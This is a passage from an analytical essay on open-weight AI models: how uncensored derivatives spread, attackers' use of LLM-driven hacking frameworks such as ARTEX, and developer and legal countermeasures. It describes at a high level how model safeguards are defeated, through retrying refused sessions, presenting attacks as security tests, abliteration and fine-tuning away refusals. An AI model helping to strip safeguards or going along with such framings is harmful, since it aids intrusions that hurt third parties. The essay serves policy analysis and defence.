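These values of *m* are only illustrative. The average of 2.4 repackaged copies per uncensored original doesn't measure *m*, because it counts conversions rather than the copies that each holder's copy leads to. A hub could get closer to measuring *m* by recording the hash of each newly uploaded model and counting how many other pages later offer an identical file.

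Careful holders can slow the spread of a harmful version by declining to copy it, which lowers *m*. But this works only if the people who want it have trouble finding each other. Suppose every holder of a harmful version mentions it to ten people. If one person in a hundred wants it, *m* is 0.1 and the copying soon stops. On a forum where fifteen in a hundred want it, *m* is 1.5, even if everybody outside the forum is restrained. The version would spread until most of the forum's interested members had it. Uncensored models, which have remained a small part of the hub without disappearing, may have spread in roughly this way.

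The Poisson assumption is also unrealistic, because most people who download a model never pass it on, while one popular page can supply thousands. Suppose 999 copies in 1,000 are never copied again, and the holder of the other uploads it to a hub, which leads to 1,500 more. The average is still 1.5, but the line of copies descending from a randomly chosen copy has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of continuing indefinitely, compared with 58 per cent for a copy that someone has uploaded successfully. A hub that promptly removes such uploads could therefore stop most lines.

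Removing files from one site doesn't always stop them from spreading. One example is ARTEX, a program that uses language models to break into computer systems. Its developer put it on GitHub in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests, and withdrew it on 8 October after reports that criminals were using it. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), it continued to spread through modified and archived copies and a paid version. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after the withdrawal.

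Some of those panels belonged to security researchers, and publicity about the attacks probably brought in others. ARTEX is also a program rather than a model, and most models are much larger files. Still, the developer's change of mind clearly didn't bring *m* below 1 immediately.

### When rarity is no comfort

Fifty copies of a harmful version are a minor problem if the harm grows in proportion to the number of copies. If each holder commits one small fraud a year, fifty holders commit fifty, and the police and banks can cope. But one user is enough to cause some harms. If each of the fifty holders had a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the model to start an epidemic, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 5 per cent.

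A model alone can't cause an epidemic, because its user also needs materials, equipment and skill. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening applies to everyone who needs the DNA, whichever model they used and however they got the model. It doesn't help with harms that a person can cause entirely through a computer.

One holder can also do more than the number of copies suggests. A person with enough rented hardware can run a thousand instances of a model from one downloaded file. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets small groups run several intrusion campaigns at once on a scale they couldn't manage before.

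Holders also have little reason to drop a harmful version when the harm falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland, much of it owned by people who had no say in releasing them. In one campaign using ARTEX, attackers looking for money broke into South Korean financial institutions and took the personal information of about 67,000 people, none of whom could have prevented the attack by choosing a safer model.

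### What attackers used in 2026

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a rise since September in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs such as ARTEX that direct a language model through the steps of an attack (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The NCSC explained that attackers combine these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The effects on victims ranged from outages to the takeover of their systems.

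Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it which services to examine or how. Ninety minutes later the system had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who recounted the attack, said that attackers had done well even with older open models from DeepSeek. He said those models' safeguards are easy to overcome, and if the model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again.

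Attackers apparently don't need an uncensored version for such work. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations, partly because they were cheap and had no visible safeguards when users presented the task as a security test. If the original model already helps attackers, the decision to publish it matters more than whether one holder in a million removes its refusals.

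It is less clear whether these attackers needed to hold the weights. ARTEX has no model of its own and sends its requests to outside providers, which may include the companies that developed the models. Attackers have also used it with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek can close the account of an attacker who uses its own service, just as the developer of a closed model could, but the attacker could then turn to another company that hosts the same weights, or run them privately. The evidence shows that open models help attackers, but not how much of that help depends on published weights, because neither the FBI's alert nor the coverage of the NCSC's report gives the share of attackers who ran their own copies.

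Illegal resellers sell access to models that other companies host, so attackers would still have had some capable models if nobody had published any weights. But a company that discovers stolen access can shut it off. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026, was competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

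Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that none of the weaknesses in the attacks it had seen were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. They were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but also noisy and so easy to detect for now. The agency thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks.

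If that is right, potential victims can protect themselves without persuading any holder to show restraint. But each organisation has to protect itself separately, and the formula for the unilateralist's curse applies to them too. Suppose 99 organisations in 100 follow the NCSC's advice. An attacker who picks 200 at random has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that doesn't. A human attacker might give up after ten, but an automated one can try all 200 with little effort. Good security protects the organisations that have it, but attackers can still find targets until almost every organisation has it.

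The agency's assessment also applies to the models of autumn 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations on 1 December to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. It called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) said that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October. If models this skilled become available for anyone to download, basic precautions may no longer stop nearly all attacks.

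### Defenders hold the same models

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders can download the same capable models as attackers. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in of July 2026. Defenders also outnumber attackers and can search their own systems with full access to the code, which attackers usually lack.

There is good evidence that AI helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. In *When AI leaves the lab*, the British government describes a month in which nine public organisations used AI models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The models could follow a vulnerability from one service into another, which conventional scanners can't do. The search cost £13,000 in model use, or about £1,400 per organisation. Staff fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. The organisations used frontier models,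 the most advanced available, so this is better evidence for giving defenders AI than for publishing weights.

Software makers have also been fixing flaws unusually fast. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. In early November, experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but neither statement included a count, so it's hard to say how far the balance between attackers and defenders had shifted.

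However, attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from having the same model. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. An attacker's program can detect at once whether a break-in has worked, and a failed attempt usually has almost no consequences. A defender's program has no signal that clear. It also works on live systems, where a faulty repair could cut off staff or stop the business, so a person has to approve each change and take responsibility for it.

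Suppose two people use the same version of Alder on a hospital's network, one to break in and one to protect it. Both find the same weakness at nine in the morning. The attacker's program tries to exploit it immediately. The defender has to check that the fix won't disconnect the machines in intensive care, and may wait until night to install it. If both could download a better model, they would find weaknesses faster, but the defender would still have to wait as long to install the fix.

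Chismon's argument is strongest for attacks on old systems that are hard to take offline. It is weaker for flaws that a software maker finds before releasing a program, because repairing those disrupts nobody. Equal access to models could therefore favour defenders in new software and attackers in old hospital networks. A developer who gave defenders a capable model some weeks before publishing its weights would help in both cases, because they could finish slow repairs before attackers had it.

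### When nobody chose the outcome

Some critics would object to dispersed control even if it produced acceptable results, because nobody is accountable for those results. Suppose fraudsters in several countries come to rely on an uncensored version of Alder. The developer had published a model that refused to help with fraud. A novelist removed its refusals in order to write crime stories. A repackager converted the novelist's version along with hundreds of others, and a hub ranked it highly because people were downloading it. Only the fraudsters intended fraud, and arresting one of them would leave the version just as easy to find.

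Each of the others can truthfully say that they made one small choice for a harmless reason. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that ARTEX's developer similarly said malicious people had abused the tool, and denied responsibility for their crimes. By the time the developer withdrew it, other people controlled so many copies that the withdrawal had little effect. By contrast, when OpenAI's update to GPT-4o harmed users, everyone knew to complain to OpenAI, which could reverse the update for all of them.

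People may still be able to change an outcome that nobody chose. The lead in city air came from the exhausts of millions of cars, and nobody decided how much there should be. Governments removed most of it by regulating the refineries that added lead to petrol, without having to negotiate with every driver. For uncensored models, the nearest equivalents of the refineries are the big hubs and the three accounts that make half the repackaged copies. A government or the public can ask them to stop distributing a particular version, whether or not they are legally liable for it.

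But drivers used up the leaded petrol they had already bought, so it eventually ran out once the supply was closed off. The fraudsters could keep running the uncensored Alder indefinitely, because running it wouldn't use it up.

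## What can a developer still settle before release?

Alder's developer can't take the model away from the fraudsters, but it did choose what the model learned, how to train it and whether to publish it. Publishing the weights is the last decision about a model that one party makes alone, so a developer who wants to limit what people who hold them later produce has to act before publishing them. Some methods for doing this stay effective much longer than others.

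### What a model can't do and what it declines to do

Suppose two versions of Alder both fail to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. One learned the answer in training and was then taught to refuse such questions, while the other never encountered the answer. A user who asks once may hardly notice the difference, but it matters as soon as somebody modifies the models.

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Much shorter training afterwards teaches it to hold a conversation and decline some requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that this later training usually adds only a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying abilities intact. Someone who wants to remove a refusal therefore only has to undo a small change, while someone who wants to add missing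 knowledge has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

An exact copy of a model keeps both its refusals and its ignorance, but a derivative may keep one better than the other. The Lisbon firm's engineer accidentally weakened Alder's refusals by training it on Portuguese contracts, but training on contracts, however many, would not teach a model virology. Ignorance should therefore persist in a model's derivatives until someone deliberately tries to end it.

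Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release. On one set of questions about biological threats, the version OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than human experts.

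### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning about a subject is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program searched the data for terms associated with biological threats. The stricter of two filters discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The milder filter sent some of these documents to a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

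The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for questions about weapons. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

To test how long the effect of filtering would last, the researchers retrained the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps (each one an adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The researchers also tried ordinary encyclopedia articles, which resembles what the Lisbon firm did with its contracts. This retraining did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled one of the leading post-training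 safeguards.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for ten thousand steps would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to retrain a model for a hundred steps can easily continue for thousands. They think the real obstacle is finding good training material. The research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

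That argument is plausible for know-how that only a few specialists have, but weak where the missing material is public. Maiwald and colleagues studied the sort of case where it is public, using protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Leaving out the viral proteins made the largest model's predictions for viruses clearly worse and left its other predictions almost unchanged. But further training restored nearly all of the lost ability for less than $80. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had warned that this might be possible.

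The cost of restoring the ability rose with the size of the model. If it kept rising in proportion, restoring the ability in a protein model a hundred times larger would cost up to $8,000. That would put off a curious student but not an organised group. Once one group had republished the restored model, everyone else could download it without repeating the work.

Filtering has become more precise since *Deep Ignorance*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test topic. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering also made the model slightly worse at biology,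 but not at less related subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for much larger models, though the trend may not continue.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can be better at recognising when to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford found this with their best filter. After the same refusal training, the filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it rarely declined anything else. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, so that users get a refusal instead of confident but wrong answers.

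*Beyond Data Filtering (2025)* describes an alternative for cases where the filter makes mistakes. During training, the developer steers a subject into a particular set of weights and later deletes them. When some of the training data was mislabeled, this removed the subject more thoroughly than filtering did. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the method also produces two models from one training run. The developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the one without those weights. So far, researchers have shown this only with fairly small models.

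### Where filtering doesn't help

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact if it can look it up. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Adding a second safeguard prevented this in the published version, but no combination they tried also withstood tampering. They argue that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That is true of a single fact, but a model might save a novice weeks of searching and piecing things together. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own fields better than novices do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also search it badly. Nobody appears to have tested this directly in large models.

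Filtering is also less effective against attitudes than against knowledge. Models trained on data without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small part of its training data, whereas rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on any particular documents. Any filter that stopped Alder from writing a fraudulent letter would also stop it from writing an honest one.

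Hacking skills are also difficult to filter out of a model, because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge. Most of the attacks that Britain's NCSC described in autumn 2026 relied on skills that a good security assistant needs. A developer who filtered out those skills would make the model less useful to the people trying to stop those attacks.

Removing only some of the training data on a subject may do very little to limit what a model learns about it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model without that reduction. Scientific facts appear in many places, so a model may learn nearly as much from half the documents as from all of them.

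### Making safeguards hard to remove

A developer can instead leave the knowledge in place and train the model to keep refusing after it is modified. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, often testing each against different kinds of tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama model with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they searched for the settings that did the most damage, as a determined attacker would.

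The researchers scored each modified model from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted only versions that kept at least 90 per cent of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies but gives incoherent answers is of little use to a criminal. After modification, all 21 models scored above 0.74. The next table compares the ordinary Llama model with two of the defended versions.

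| Version of Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | General ability before tampering | Harmfulness after the worst tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL, which separates the model's internal handling of harmful and harmless requests | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR, which rehearses tampering during training | 0.18 | 0.76 |

TAR gave some protection, but it lowered the model's general ability so much that few users would accept it. Part of the drop came from not following the required answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues applied two other methods themselves. These reduced Llama models' scores on the general test to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is no better than guessing, and the harmful answers still came back.

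The defences worked better against mild tampering. With carefully chosen settings, one of them cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score after a weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. CRL also somewhat reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning. Such methods might therefore have preserved more of Alder's refusals while the Lisbon engineer trained it on contracts, but they would not have stopped someone who set out to remove those refusals.

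Independent tests have repeatedly found such safeguards less durable than first reported. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of retraining, while outside testers usually need only several hundred to undo them. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing subjects during pretraining, likewise notes that stronger tests have found substantially less durability than earlier researchers reported. Özcan and colleagues call built-in safeguards promising but still at an early stage. Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining will always undo them, so a developer can at most hope to make removing them burdensome.

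### Testing the worst version first

A developer that can't prevent harmful modifications can still make them privately before release to see how bad they are. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss, assuming attackers with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model until it almost never refused. They then made one version as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another at hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

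The biology version beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1, then among the best open-weight models. The hacking version barely improved on the original and, without hints, failed every exercise in a simulated network.

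OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers judged that the modified models fell below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. OpenAI also argued that on most of the biology tests, some open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss.

This is much better evidence than a count of refusals, since it measures what someone with the weights could produce. OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison may have exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. But OpenAI also used fairly simple tools and didn't try putting back the biology documents it had removed. Such a test can only show that the worst possible version is at least as bad as the one the testers made.

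The result also goes out of date. OpenAI tested what a skilled team could do with gpt-oss in 2025, but people will still be able to download the same weights in 2030 and use them with better software and training methods. A company with a closed model can repeat the test each year and add safeguards if the result gets worse. Small increases in risk also add up over successive releases, so Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the marginal risk.

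### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few partners, then through an API, and finally by publishing the weights. It can stop or change course at any point before the weights are published. Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models into three categories. Green-zone models can go straight to publication, yellow-zone models need extra safeguards, gradual release or restricted access, and developers should hold back red-zone models. Because nobody can supervise the copies after publication, the framework would put an open-weight model in a stricter category than a closed model of the same ability.

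Z.AI, which helped write the framework, had released GLM-5.3 in stages a few months earlier. On 14 August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it announced that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company had deliberately trained the model to find such flaws. During the delay, selected security partners would have access to the model and Z.AI would strengthen its safeguards. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Wagner may not be impartial, since Concordia AI is Z.AI's partner in the framework.

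After the two weeks, Z.AI published the weights. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists benchmark scores and explains how to run the model locally. By early October, Hugging Face was removing a derivative whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other people had evidently got past the added safeguards soon after the release.

The delay may still have been useful, because it gave defenders a head start. An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.3 later would gain nothing from rediscovering a flaw that everyone had already fixed. But eWeek reports that Z.AI listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. That is about nine per project, and many such projects depend on a few volunteers. Two weeks is probably enough for the best-run projects to publish fixes, but much too short for an old hospital network to install them.

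A simple calculation helps with choosing the length of a delay. Let *c* be the benefit that the public loses while it waits, *p* the probability that the model is too dangerous to publish, *d* the probability that testing during the delay would reveal this, and *L* the net harm that withholding a dangerous model would prevent. Waiting is worthwhile if

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

Suppose Alder's developer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that publishing would do harm equal to 1,000 weeks of the model's benefits. If two weeks of testing would reveal the danger half the time, the expected harm avoided is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 10 weeks of benefits, well above the two weeks lost to the delay. If the tests would reveal it only one time in twenty, the expected harm avoided falls to one week of benefits, which is less than the delay loses. A developer who learns nothing while waiting, or who will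 publish whatever the tests show, gains only the defenders' head start.

### Publishing a weaker model, or none

A developer can also publish a small model and sell access to the large one. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so an attacker would gain less from a small one. The public might lose less than expected, since most downloads are already of small models. Researchers and organisations with their own powerful hardware would lose the most. Hugging Face, for example, might not have been able to analyse the July break-in with a model small enough for a laptop.

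Keeping a model small is not a permanent guarantee, because small models keep improving. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continues. Developers also differ in what they mean by "small". Z.AI also published GLM-5.3 Flash, the lighter version of GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Flash has 320 billion weights. That is forty times as many as Alder has.

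A developer could wait a year before releasing each model's weights. Defenders could use the model through an API in the meantime, and the developer would learn from a year of actual use and misuse. People holding the published weights would always be a year behind the developer's latest model. But a model that could help start an epidemic in 2026 could do the same in 2027 unless governments and DNA suppliers had used the year to improve their defences.

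Withholding the weights is the only choice that keeps all the others available, because a developer can publish them later but can't take them back. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld the weights of their most capable hacking models, which organisations must register to use. Other American companies still plan open releases. Tse and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, in support of opening access gradually. They also cite Meta's acknowledgement, in its safety framework, that nobody yet has good methods for monitoring published models.

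Keeping weights private leaves users dependent on the developer, and it didn't stop OpenAI from losing control of its models in July. It protects the public only while no comparable model is available elsewhere.

### When other developers publish anyway

In the calculation above, *L*, the harm that withholding would prevent, depends partly on how soon a rival publishes an equally dangerous model. Suppose a model would cause 10 serious crimes a month if anyone could download it. Withholding it would prevent 120 crimes if no rival could match it for a year, but only about five if a rival were going to publish an equally dangerous model in two weeks. DeepSeek and Alibaba followed gpt-oss with their own models within weeks, so another month's delay by OpenAI would have achieved little unless it had changed what they did.

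Withholding a model matters most when it is well ahead of everything people can already download. If the model is slightly behind the leaders, withholding it would change almost nothing. Tse and colleagues therefore want the most intensive testing for open releases that would exceed the best closed models, and lighter checks for models far behind.

Filtering can be useful even when rivals don't filter, because most people don't choose a base model for its knowledge of pathogens. If Alder were popular because it was good at contracts and mathematics, thousands of derivatives would also lack knowledge of virology, and few of their makers would notice. This hitchhiking would benefit the public by lowering the chance that an ordinary user stumbles on dangerous help, or that a thief who steals a company's assistant can get such help from it. Someone who wanted that knowledge would still download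 a different model.

Petropoulos and colleagues object that each developer now decides alone, by its own standards, whether a release is safe. Shared standards would be worth more than the same caution from one company, because one company's delay helps only until a rival publishes a similar model. Suppose three developers' models reach a dangerous level of ability in January, March and June. If only the January developer withholds its model, the public gets two more months to prepare. If the March developer does too, the public gets five. But if the January developer publishes at once, withholding the March model gains no time.

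## Can holders be identified and held responsible?

Once Alder's developer has published the model, it has no technical way to control the copies, but it may still have a legal one. Suppose Alder's licence forbids fraud and somebody uses a derivative to write fraudulent letters. The developer could sue if it discovered the fraud, could show that the derivative came from Alder, could identify the fraudster and had a right that a court would enforce. A government can create that right by passing a law, but it would still have to find the fraudster.

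### Licences with conditions on use

Some licences let anyone run and alter a model except for certain purposes. The list of forbidden purposes, called an acceptable use policy, may be part of the licence, as it is for Meta's Llama models, or a separate document. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that only 106 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had an acceptable use policy.

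A policy can also conflict with the licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it, and most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't limit what they can be used for. Apache also doesn't require users to accept any terms before they start using a model. Someone who read only the card and the licence would not know that Alibaba has further restrictions. American courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms that a website only links to, unless the user knew or should have known about them.

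Developers may not own anything they can license. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't cover weights, which a court could see as purely functional. Copyright would give Alder's developer a claim against anyone who copied the model without permission. Without copyright, the licence is at most a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. If the Lisbon firm clicked "accept" before downloading Alder, the developer could sue the firm for breach, but not the thousands of people who installed the note-taking application and never saw the licence. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows.

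When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended some users' accounts, but none had asked a court for damages or an injunction. Almost all licences for open image generators such as Stable Diffusion forbid making sexual images of people without their consent. Many people had done so, but no developer had sued them. Meta's lawyers have since got the Heretic project to take down its Llama derivatives, apparently without testing the licence in court.

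Public authorities can act against misuse without relying on a model's licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued companies that had modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relies on California's business law, so the city doesn't have to own the models or prove that anyone accepted the developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley prefer this route. They think legislatures should decide which uses of AI are wrong, partly because companies also use their terms to hinder competitors and honest researchers.

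*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* instead recommends new licences, written for open-weight models, that include the use policy. Such a licence would remove the contradiction in Qwen's documents and give users clear notice. But it wouldn't create a copyright in the weights or let the developer see what people do with their copies.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or company that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties.

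This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft, whether or not the weights are public. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

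The exemption requires a licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute the model. A developer who forbids some uses, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* recommends, might therefore lose the exemption.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Suppose the developer trained Alder's eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and the Lisbon firm then trained them on 5,000 contracts of 4,000 tokens each, going through the set three times.

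| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of Alder's original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder itself | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | All of it |
| Threshold for a modifier | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | One third |
| Alder-Contracts | 60 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | One part in 250,000 |

The firm would have to train on about 83,000 times as much text to become a provider. If it couldn't find out or estimate how much computing was used to train Alder, the threshold would instead be a third of 10²³ operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. That is still more than 11,000 times the computing the firm used for its own training.

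The threshold measures the effort behind a change, but dangerous changes can take very little effort. Abliteration needs almost no training. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on biology using up to 305 million tokens, about one part in 49,000 of Alder's original training. Anyone could make either change to Alder without coming near the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this as a case-by-case judgement, so a dangerous modification that took little compute might conceivably count. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines,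 and it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, they would have to document only their own changes and the new training data.

The Commission set the threshold high to avoid burdening people who build on existing models. A low threshold would have required paperwork from tens of thousands of hobbyists, most of whose models have few users.

Developers outside the EU can pass their duties to companies that use their models. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that if a developer explicitly excludes use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider. If an American developer excluded EU use, the programmer of the note-taking application would become the provider and have to summarise training data they had never seen.

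The EU has a stricter rule for sexual images. A regulation of July 2026 bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026 to putting such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* adds that the ban covers systems built for this purpose, and also systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions.

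Publishing these systems openly doesn't exempt their makers from the ban, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited ones (Orrick, *The EU AI Act*, 2024). It is less clear how the ban applies to a hub. An adapter that reproduces a celebrity's face does nothing until someone loads it into an image generator, so lawyers could argue over whether the file alone is an "AI system".

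### American, British and Chinese rules

In the United States, California has gone furthest towards regulating models by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to disclose safety risks, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times as many as were used to train Alder. A stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to certify the safety of frontier models. Nobel and colleagues argue that no open-weight frontier model could have met its conditions, since a developer can't maintain safeguards on copies that other people hold.

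Under California's AI Transparency Act, covered developers must build hidden markers into the content their systems generate and require licensees to keep the markers working. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled them, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. A developer can enforce this against an API customer by closing the account, but a licensee who has the weights can ignore the revocation. The developer would then need a court to enforce the licence, and Henderson and Lemley question whether licences of this kind are enforceable.

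US export policy has treated published weights more leniently than private ones. Nobel and colleagues explain that posting controlled technology on a website that foreigners can use counts as exporting it, so a ban on exporting open weights would in practice ban publishing them in the United States. Courts have also held that the constitutional right to free speech can protect source code. Legal scholars disagree about whether it protects weights, which people can't read the way they read code.

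Voluntary testing can cover open-weight models, but it is most useful before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute access to major new models before and after release. Such an agreement binds only the companies that sign it. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was able to evaluate DeepSeek's models in 2025 without an agreement because DeepSeek had already published the weights. By then, a bad result couldn't have stopped the release.

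In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would make it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, with up to five years in prison. In December 2025 it also announced plans to ban "nudification" tools. A possession offence applies to anyone who holds even a single copy, whether or not they have published or modified anything.

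China's main rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A Chinese company that hosts Alder for customers would therefore have to follow them, but a laboratory that keeps a copy for its own research would not.

### Tracing a model's ancestors

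Enforcing a licence or finding the source of a flaw may require knowing which model another was derived from. Uploaders can state this in a tag on a model hub, but they can also leave the tag out or get it wrong. The derived model's weights also contain evidence of its origin.

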